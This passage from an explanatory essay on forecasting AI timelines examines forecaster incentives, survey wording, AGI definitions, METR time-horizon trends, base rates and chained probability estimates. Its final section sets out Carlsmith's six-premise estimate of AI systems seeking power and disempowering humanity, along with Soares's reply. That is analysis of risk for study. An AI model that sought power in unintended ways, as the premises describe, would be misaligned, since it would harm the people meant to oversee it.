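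The law does not seem to hold for human-level AI. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The law also implies that a 70-year-old would predict a much shorter wait than a 30-year-old, but AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports practically no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017). One possible reason is that human-level AI might not save a person's life directly, as uploading might.

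AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) brings these estimates together: up to a few decades for selection, less than a decade for publication, and little or nothing for the Maes–Garreau law. They come mostly from old predictions about human-level AI, for which the right answer is still unknown. Adding twenty or thirty years to every new forecast on this basis would be a mistake, since researchers have recently expected AI to reach given test scores later than it did. A person's AGI date is also a poor guide to their accuracy on nearer questions. Epoch AI found that AI Digest's respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later.

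It is more useful to compare forecasts from people who were chosen in different ways. If an AGI researcher, a forecaster with no stake in AI and the respondents to a broad survey all give similar dates for the same event, the way they were chosen can't be biasing the dates much. If their dates differ by twenty years, the reader should ask what the researcher knows that the others don't.

### What forecasters gain from a date

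Predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon helps leaders of AI companies raise money and recruit staff. 80,000 Hours gives this as a reason to discount their forecasts but thinks it would be wrong to ignore them. These leaders see new models months before the public does, and they have been among the most accurate forecasters of recent progress, though they have tended to overestimate it.

Other forecasters have something at stake too. A critic who has said for years that language models are a dead end would be embarrassed if they led to AGI by 2030. Safety researchers may get more funding and attention if people think AGI is close, though they lose credibility when a date they predicted passes without it. A company that wants to avoid regulation may find it convenient to say dangerous systems are far away. It is hard to tell how much these incentives change what people predict, partly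 because many of them chose their jobs based on beliefs they already held.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted on 10 March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, transcript, 2025). The prediction is specific enough to check, but he did not say whose code he meant.

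If he meant all the code in the world, he was very wrong. After the six months, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI was generating about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that went into use. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence for the exact figures, but it is hard to believe the true share was near 90%.

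The prediction was more accurate for Anthropic alone, but it was still too early. In October 2025, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that AI was not yet writing 90% of the company's code. Three months later, Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported that the head of Anthropic's programming tool had written no code by hand for more than two months, though someone in that job is hardly representative. According to VibeCodeHQ, Anthropic put the share of its code written by Claude at more than 80% in May 2026.

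Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to a document that Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported the figure in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in impressing investors, but it could face lawsuits over false statements in such a document, so this is stronger evidence than a remark on stage.

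If the figures for May and September measure the same thing, Anthropic passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after Amodei spoke. He had predicted it would take six months at most, so he was roughly a year too early. His more tentative prediction for twelve months also failed. But the share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, and someone who dismissed Amodei as a salesman and expected the share to reach only 25% by September 2026 would have been much further off.

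Amodei's prediction also concerned the share of code written by AI, a measure that makes AI's contribution sound larger than it is. In its version of the October 2025 analysis, Redwood Research guessed that AI writing 90% of code would raise programmers' productivity less than twofold, rather than tenfold, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value. METR (2026) adds that AI may use more than twice as many lines as a human to do the same thing.

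Claude's share of research looks quite different from its share of code. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August 2026. "Leading" means that Claude could do most of a task from a brief instruction, under human supervision.

### Why a motive does not refute a claim

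If someone would make a claim whether or not it was true, hearing the claim should change a listener's mind very little. But it is no reason to believe the opposite. Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance, and then a company leader announces that it is coming by 2030. The reader thinks there was a 95% chance of this announcement if AGI really is coming by then, and an 80% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the reader's new probability should be

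(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 0.34.

The announcement raises the estimate from 30% to 34%. If the leader had been equally likely to make it whether or not AGI was coming, the estimate would have stayed at 30%. It should fall only in the odd case that leaders are more likely to announce AGI when it isn't coming.

Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true, then hears it from someone who would make it with a probability of 60% if it were true and 10% if it were false. The reader's estimate should rise to 72%. A statement against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence because the speaker is less likely to make it if it is false. Examples include a company leader admitting that progress has slowed, or a long-standing critic of AI moving a forecast date earlier.

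The calculation covers only what a reader can learn from the fact that someone made a claim. If the leader also gives reasons, such as a trend in test scores, a reader can check those reasons without trusting the leader.

### Two ways of asking the same question

Surveys of researchers include people with many different motives, but the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers about several kinds of AI progress for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked, for example, when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continued without major disruption.

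The researchers answered this question in one of two forms. Half gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with a clear forecast should give consistent answers to both, because saying the chance will reach 50% in 20 years is the same as giving a 50% probability that it will happen within 20 years.

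The two forms gave very different dates. The combined forecast reached 50% in 17 years, or about 2040, when the survey fixed the probabilities, and in 34 years, or about 2057, when it fixed the years. Earlier rounds showed the same pattern, as did a separate survey in 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that fixing the probabilities in that survey made the predicted wait 57% shorter.

Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight and arrived at 2047. That is the date most people quote from the survey, although neither half of the respondents gave it. If the researchers had used only one form, the date would have been about seven years earlier or ten years later.

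This matters less when comparing rounds that used the same mixture of questions. The combined date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. That 13-year shift is smaller than the 17-year gap between the two forms, but the wording did not cause it. Even the form that produced the longer wait in 2023 gave 34 years, which is shorter than the combined wait of 37 years in 2022.

A larger discrepancy appears when researchers forecast the automation of jobs instead of tasks. Other respondents had to say when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first round of the survey, and the gap has appeared in every round for which Grace and colleagues compare the two:

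| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do all tasks | 50% chance that machines can do all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These answers are hard to reconcile. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do the surgeon's job too. The chance that machines can do all occupations by a given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance that they can do all tasks. The survey randomly assigned the two questions to different researchers, so perhaps nobody contradicted themselves, but two large random groups should not differ by 69 years on nearly the same event.

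Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles that the word "task" would not. Some may have forecast when employers would actually replace people, although they were instructed to consider only feasibility. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

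A journalist can use the same survey to report that AI researchers expect machines to surpass humans in 2047 or in 2116, and quote the figures correctly either way. This doesn't show which date is better.

### What counts as AGI

The LEAP panel's definition of AGI is one of the most demanding. In the panel's April and May 2026 survey, the median expert forecast AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

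LEAP counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also be for sale, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as paying a human to do the work. A system that surpassed almost every lawyer, engineer and scientist would still not qualify if it fell short of that standard in tax advice, if it cost ten times as much as a human, or if its developer kept it for internal use. Any of these could put LEAP's date for AGI years after AI had begun to transform most office work.

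The date also depends on a vote, because AGI counts as having arrived only when more than half of LEAP's panellists agree that it exists. The vote lets the institute settle a question on which people will surely disagree, but the panel could recognise AGI late or declare it too soon. A footnote to the institute's summary confuses the definition by describing AGI as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the top human is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but doing so on "the vast majority" of tasks may be a lower bar for breadth than covering nearly all tasks in every occupation.

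Furthermore, 2050 is a conditional date. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100. Only on the assumption that this happens did the median expert put AGI in 2050. Multiplying the two gives the overall chance by 2050:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40.

The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057 rather than 2050. This is approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

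Other well-known forecasts use different tests:

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–13 | Machines can do most professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | One system meets four conditions, including some ability in robotics | 2033 |
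| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI on sale outperforms top professionals in all mainly non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The forecasts from Metaculus, an online forecasting site, and LEAP's experts are 17 years apart, although they were made within a few months of each other. Some of the gap is probably due to the definitions. 80,000 Hours considers Metaculus's definition too strict because it requires skill in robotics, which an AI scientist would not need, and too lenient because it does not require long independent projects or original scientific ideas. A system could therefore meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The forecasters also differ, since Metaculus seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

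Two forecasts can show whether opinion has changed only if the same group answered the same question. The move from 2047 to 2050 in the table therefore doesn't show that experts became less impressed with AI between 2023 and 2026. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, which should make its date earlier, but it also requires the panel's vote and a commercial product. Company leaders' dates are the hardest to compare because the leaders often don't define AGI.

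### Most likely year, median and mean

Even a forecaster who defines AGI precisely can report more than one date. AGI can't arrive before today, but it could arrive centuries from now, so most forecasts are right-skewed, meaning they have a long tail of late dates. The mode (the most likely date) is then earlier than the median (the date by which the chance reaches 50%), which is earlier than the mean (the probability-weighted average of the possible dates).

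A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, shows how far apart they can be. If the median wait is m and the width of the bell curve is σ, then

mode = m·e^(−σ²)

mean = m·e^(σ²/2).

With a median of four years and σ = 1, the mode is 4 × 0.37, or about 1.5 years, and the mean is 4 × 1.65, or about 6.6 years. A forecaster who held this view at the start of 2026 could truthfully give the date of AGI as the middle of 2027, the start of 2030 or the second half of 2032.

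In this example, even the most likely date has a low probability. The forecaster gives AGI a 16% chance of arriving within the first 1.5 years. The most likely calendar year, 2027, also has a chance of about 16%, which leaves 84% for other years. If 2027 ends without AGI, a critic would be wrong to say that the forecast had failed, because the forecaster expected that outcome.

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes a scenario in which AI surpasses humans within a few years. Many readers mistakenly took the title to mean that its authors expected AGI in 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Epoch AI reports that one of them, Eli Lifland, had a median of around 2031 when he wrote a post comparing his views with those of a forecaster who expected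 AGI much later.

A scenario has to follow one sequence of events, and it is reasonable to choose a likely one. Still, the misunderstanding was easy to foresee, since a title with a single year leaves out the later dates that the authors also thought possible. The length of the tail also matters, because two forecasters could both name 2027 as the most likely year while one had a median of 2028 and the other of 2035.

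The choice between median and mean causes similar trouble when researchers combine many people's answers. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median respondent expected a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, but the mean of the same answers was 2081. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, so if one of the 170 had changed an answer from 2040 to 5000, the mean would have moved about 17 years later and the median would hardly have changed. The mean also excluded seven people who answered "never", because that answer has no year to average. For dates like these, the median is usually the better summary, though it doesn't show how widely the experts disagree.

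### When the reported number answers another question

The institute behind LEAP made a subtler mistake in its first report on the panel. The report originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. In that scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The experts had actually predicted what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose "rapid" over "moderate" and "slow" in 2030, not the probability that "rapid" would be the closest match.

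The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why the two numbers can differ. Suppose an expert thinks that there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, the expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it isn't, 20% of the panel to choose it anyway. The expert's best prediction for the panel's vote is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

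Reporting this answer as a probability would overstate the expert's belief by 13 percentage points. Someone who was certain that progress would not be rapid could still honestly answer 20%. Readers cannot work back from the reported 23% to what the experts believed, because nobody asked the experts how well they expected the panel to judge.

Many of them may also have misread the question, which ran to three and a half pages because it described all three scenarios. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The versions are also mixed up in the report itself, where a footnote describes yet another question, about the probability that the panel would choose each scenario. The 23% therefore probably combines predictions of the panel's vote with probabilities of rapid progress.

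After titotal and another critic, Yarrow Bouchard, raised the problem, the institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended asking about the vote by saying that it will be able to score predictions of a vote in 2030, when people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. It also pointed out that the report's main findings did not depend on this question. Both points are fair, but the question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole, and the 23% was an obvious figure for others to quote.

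titotal recommends asking experts directly for the probability of each scenario, and then asking a separate question about the vote that the institute can score. Bouchard had a further objection, which the correction does not address. Even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, so an expert who expected less than that had no suitable option. The experts were predicting which of three descriptions the panel would find closest, and the panel could choose "rapid" in 2030 even if much of what that scenario describes had not happened.

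## Making a first estimate from trends, base rates and chains of steps

Someone who can't find a published forecast of the right event has to make one. Results from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament suggest starting with a simple rule, such as predicting no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters failed to beat these two rules, which anyone could apply without knowing the subject.

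The rules did well partly because many of the tournament's questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly, which kept to their trends. A person who thinks hard about such a question can usually find a reason to expect the event to happen or the trend to break. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

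For AI, the trend is usually a better starting point than an assumption of no change. That assumption would have been badly wrong for AI's test scores, which rose much faster than most participants expected. A forecaster can also start from a base rate (how often something happened in comparable past cases) or from a chain of steps that all have to happen. Extending a trend gives dates that are too early if its causes are running out. A base rate depends heavily on which past cases the forecaster picks, and a long chain of steps tends to give too low a probability.

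### Extending the time-horizon trend

METR's time horizon is the most widely used trend in forecasts of AI. METR pays skilled people to attempt software tasks and, for most tasks, measures difficulty by the average time of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

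On 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The institute's LEAP panel had to forecast the longest by the end of the year, about 8.4 months later. If the horizon doubles every d months, the answer in hours is

1.5 × 2^(8.4/d).

The choice of d matters a great deal. METR's original estimate, from models released between 2019 and 2025, was about seven months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland had been using 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo then cut to four and Lifland to 4.5. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 89 days, or about three months, for models released since 2024.

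| Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 hours |
| 5.5 months | 4.3 hours |
| 4 months | 6.4 hours |
| 89 days | 10.9 hours |

The median LEAP expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The slowest trend gives almost exactly the same result. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the expected increase had already happened with more than seven months to go. Todd had forecast six hours and in October thought this was on track.

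The experts' longer forecast departs much further from the trend. They gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours takes only 1.2 doublings, so a date in 2030 implies a doubling time of at least 29 months. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a sharp slowdown, and the medians for the two questions may come from different experts. But anyone who gives such a date should be able to say what will slow the trend and roughly when.

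The calculation also starts too late. It counts from 20 April, the date of the survey, but METR's trend is based on models' release dates. If the model with the 1.5-hour horizon was already two months old, the table leaves out two months of growth. With a four-month doubling time, including them would raise the forecast from 6.4 hours to about 9.

### Long trends and recent trends

A trend fitted to many years averages out chance differences between models, but it also averages over periods when progress had different causes. A trend fitted to the last two years reflects changes sooner, but it includes so few models that one unusual result can skew it. Forecasters who can't decide between the two often choose a number in between, as Todd did in early 2025.

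Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a similar compromise. In January 2026 the longest 50% horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra, who now works at METR, raised this to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend was real. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would have given about 47 hours, above Cotra's 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours.

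A single middle number doesn't show what the forecaster is unsure about. Someone who thinks doubling times of seven months and four months are equally likely should expect an 80% horizon of either about 3.4 or about 6.4 hours at the end of 2026, and should give a range that includes both. The gap between the two trends also grows with time. The faster trend gives a horizon less than twice as long as the slower one after 8.4 months, but more than 14 times as long after three years.

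The level of the time horizon is less certain than its growth rate. Cotra notes that the 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were consistently off by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. At four months per doubling, an error that large would shift the date of any milestone by about five months, which matters a lot for a forecast of next year but very little for a forecast of 2035.

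The estimated growth rate also depends on which tasks are used. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Older models scored lower on the new set and some recent ones scored higher, so the trend line became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall, but says they probably measure a slightly different trend.

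The same proportional increase in how long a task takes a person may not always add the same difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so much of the growth between them was in the range where difficulty barely rises. Extending the trend from that period alone could give dates that are too early. This effect can't explain all the recent fast growth, however, because the horizon kept growing quickly well after it passed 30 minutes.

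### Putting test scores on a log-odds scale

Most AI tests report a percentage, and a percentage can't keep doubling. Nor does it usually rise by the same number of points each year. Scores tend to rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. Converting them to log-odds often makes this curve nearly straight. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that:

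ln(p / (1 − p)).

A score of 2% has odds of 1 to 49, and a score of 4% has odds of 1 to 24, so going from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by about 2.04. The same step on the log-odds scale takes other scores much further in percentage points:

| Score before | Score after an equal step |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 96% | 98% |

Todd's method of doubling the score would take 10% to 20%, so it is close to this at the low end.

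METR's own method shows why the log-odds scale is a sensible choice. Its curve assumes that

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t),

where p is the chance that a model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon and β says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each time h doubles, the right-hand side grows by β, whatever the length of the task. If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, then, the log-odds of success on any given task rise in a straight line. The formula also implies that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate as long as β stays the same, and METR finds that their trends are very similar. This is the reason for using doubling times from the 50% horizon in a forecast of the 80% horizon.

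FrontierMath scores give a rough check on extrapolating trends. The best score was 2% when AI Digest's survey opened around the start of 2025, and about 41% at the end of that year. Adding the same number of percentage points each month gives about 70% by September 2026, and adding the same log-odds each month gives about 91%. The actual score was 94%.

The log-odds forecast was clearly better, but it was sensitive to where the trend began, and changing the scale does little to help a forecaster who has misjudged the pace. Someone who started from the score of about 25% that OpenAI announced during the survey would have predicted about 55% for September 2026 on the log-odds scale and about 53% by adding percentage points.

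### When a trend misleads

Some tests have a ceiling below 100% because some of their questions are faulty or don't give enough information to answer. If the ceiling is 85%, a model scoring 80% has almost reached it, but the ordinary log-odds formula treats the model as having plenty of room to improve. Replacing the 1 in the formula with the ceiling fixes this, if someone has checked the questions well enough to know the ceiling. Multiple-choice tests also have a floor, since guessing among four answers gives 25%.

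METR warned in May 2026 that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because the newest models were failing few of the available tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and had to estimate the times for the rest. If the trend flattens near 16 hours, the reason may only be that the test has too few hard tasks.

A trend can also slow because its inputs do. Todd's 2025 forecast rested on four inputs: training on more data and computing power, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success), giving models more time to reason, and better software for running them as agents. Suppose that a company spends 1% of its computing power on reinforcement learning. It can increase that share tenfold in a year without building anything, but once the share reaches 50%, it can at most double. After that, reinforcement learning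 can grow only as fast as the company's total computing power. Some forecasters therefore expected the fast trend since 2024 to slow in 2026 or 2027. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) still puts the doubling time since 2024 at three to four months, citing METR's November 2026 results, so a slowdown had not become obvious by then. Forecasters can use this argument to examine how fast each input can still grow, but it doesn't imply that every fast trend must soon end.

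The most serious problem is that a test may stop tracking useful work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Companies can use reinforcement learning on such tasks much more easily than on deciding what research to do next. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented new METR results that included longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests of AI useful. But the best models had improved over the previous year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this work.

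According to figures OpenAI has published for its own employees' tasks, its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but on only a quarter of complex programming tasks related to running models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts based on time horizons are badly misleading. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon implied by benchmark scores is 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI finds for the same models in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark horizon is itself an estimate, which Naam gets by converting scores on a general index of AI ability into METR horizons.

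The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no model could complete, for example because the model lacks access to a file it needs. If 15% of tasks are like this, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. This could explain some of the gap, but probably not a factor of 33.

The gap's effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap is growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the horizon for real work also doubles every four months, real work is only about 20 months behind the benchmark, and a forecaster can add 20 months. If the real-work horizon grows more slowly, the delay gets longer every year. Naam finds that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. This growth rate is the right thing to measure, but four months at one company is too little to establish whether the gap is growing.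 Until there is more data, it makes sense to use the benchmark trend to forecast benchmarks and to allow a long and uncertain delay for anything that depends on open-ended work.

### Base rates and the choice of past cases

A base rate protects against a different mistake, which is getting so absorbed in the details of AI that one forgets how such things usually go. Statisticians call the set of past cases a reference class. AI belongs to many of them, and they give different answers:

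| Past cases | What they suggest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, the internet and other general-purpose technologies | Decades pass between the invention and large effects on daily life | They show how fast people adopt a technology, not when AI will reach a given ability |
| Predictions of human-level AI | Every deadline so far has passed without it | A prediction can't come true before the first success |
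| The arrival of humans among other animals | A more capable kind of mind can come to dominate the rest | There is only one case, and it took many thousands of years |

Even after choosing the past cases, the forecaster has to decide what to count. Laplace's rule of succession gives a starting probability for something that has never happened. After n failed attempts, the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is

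m / (n + m + 1).

AI research began as a field in 1956. If each year counts as one attempt, there were 70 failures by 2026, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. But researchers have far more money and computing power than they had in 1956, so a year may be the wrong unit. If attempts are units of research effort, and the next ten years contain as much effort as all the years before, the same formula gives a chance close to 50%.

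In a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried many versions of this calculation and reached a central estimate of about 8% for AGI by 2036. He deliberately left out any evidence about how close AI already was. Such a figure was a reasonable starting point in 2021, but a forecast made in 2026 needs to include that evidence.

The case for a slow default applies to how quickly AI will change the world, as well as to the date of AGI. Williams describes a "superintelligence perspective" on which AI will soon automate AI research, surpass humans at almost everything and transform the world shortly afterwards. On this view, the largest and fastest change in human history will happen within a few years. But as Williams puts it, "Crazy things rarely happen," and earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to change how people live. For example, the first commercial power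 stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors did not provide half of the mechanical power in American factories until about 1920, partly because owners had to rebuild their factories to get much benefit from them.

One reply is that the history of electricity shows how long factories took to change, which is weak evidence of how soon AI will be able to do a job. A forecaster can believe both that AI will surpass human scientists by 2030 and that most hospitals will take another 20 years to make full use of it. Forecasters also already have plenty of evidence about AI itself, including the growth of what is perhaps the fastest-growing industry in history. And a rule against expecting things that sound crazy has a bad record at the moments that matter most. For example, someone in 1750 who extrapolated the economic growth of the previous thousand years would have missed the Industrial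 Revolution.

Those who assume slow change by default can answer that even a superintelligence would need factories, clinical trials and permission. That seems right for now, since most forecasts of little change in GDP and jobs have been accurate, while forecasts of AI test scores have been too low. The history of electricity is therefore a good starting point for forecasting AI's adoption, but not its abilities. Williams is sympathetic to the sceptics but thinks their arguments show at most that AI's impact will be slower and smaller than the enthusiasts expect, not that the enthusiasts have the direction wrong.

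Forecasters can get almost any answer by choosing which past cases to use, so it is easy to pick the ones that support what they already believe. The simplest protection is to write down several reference classes, and the unit for each, before working out what they imply. If they give 12% and 50%, the first estimate should be uncertain enough to allow for both.

### Chains of steps

Many forecasts of advanced AI are stories in which one event leads to another. Adding detail makes a story more vivid and often more believable, but never more likely. People who rate a detailed story as more probable than one of its parts commit the conjunction fallacy.

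Even professional forecasters can rate a chain of events as more likely than one of its steps. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though this scenario includes the suspension that the first group was asked about. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension that the first group had not thought of.

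The usual remedy is to list the steps, give each one a probability and multiply. Ten steps that are each 90% likely have only a 35% chance of all happening. People also forget this when they plan their own projects, which is one cause of the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a project will take).

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the remedy causes an opposite error, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost anything looks improbable when divided into enough stages. His best-known example is from August 2015, when the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gives about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination the following year.

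Yudkowsky attributes this to people failing to imagine the world as it would be after the earlier stages had happened. A candidate who has survived four stages has probably shown that the doubts about him were wrong, so his chance at the fifth should be much higher than it looked at the start. People are also reluctant to say that any stage is 98% likely, and they forget that an event can happen without passing through every listed stage.

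*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) applies the method to a speed forecast. It multiplies the probabilities of ten steps and gets 0.4%, although their geometric mean is about 58%. The steps include developing cheap, capable robots and avoiding serious delays from regulation, war, pandemics and economic depression. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, which avoids the crudest form of the error. But the chain includes robots only because the paper's definition of AGI covers physical work. An AI that could do every office job by 2043 would not count, and forecasting that event requires a shorter chain.

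### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain about AI risk comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2021 report on whether AI that seeks power is an existential risk. Carlsmith set out six premises, all about what happens by 2070, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
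| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

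The full calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reviewed the report and objected that dividing the argument into steps like this makes the final estimate of risk too low. He thinks disaster could happen in many ways, while a good outcome requires several things to go right. One could therefore estimate the chance of a good outcome instead. Suppose that humanity avoids catastrophe only if researchers learn to control advanced AI, every leading company uses their methods, governments stop anyone who won't, and nobody steals the most powerful systems. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 41% and the risk is 59%.

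Soares's objection shows that the choice of which outcome to divide into steps can change the answer substantially, even when every individual probability sounds moderate. It does not show that 5% is wrong. The reversed chain has the same weakness, since humanity might survive without one of those four things, for instance because controlling AI turns out to be easy.

Small biases also multiply. If Carlsmith's first five probabilities were each ten percentage points too low, the answer would be 12% instead of 5%. If each were ten points too high, it would be under 2%. Few people could say whether the right number for one of these premises is 40% or 50%, yet consistent errors of that size make the higher result more than six times the lower one. In 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, and modest changes to several premises are enough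 to double the total in this way.

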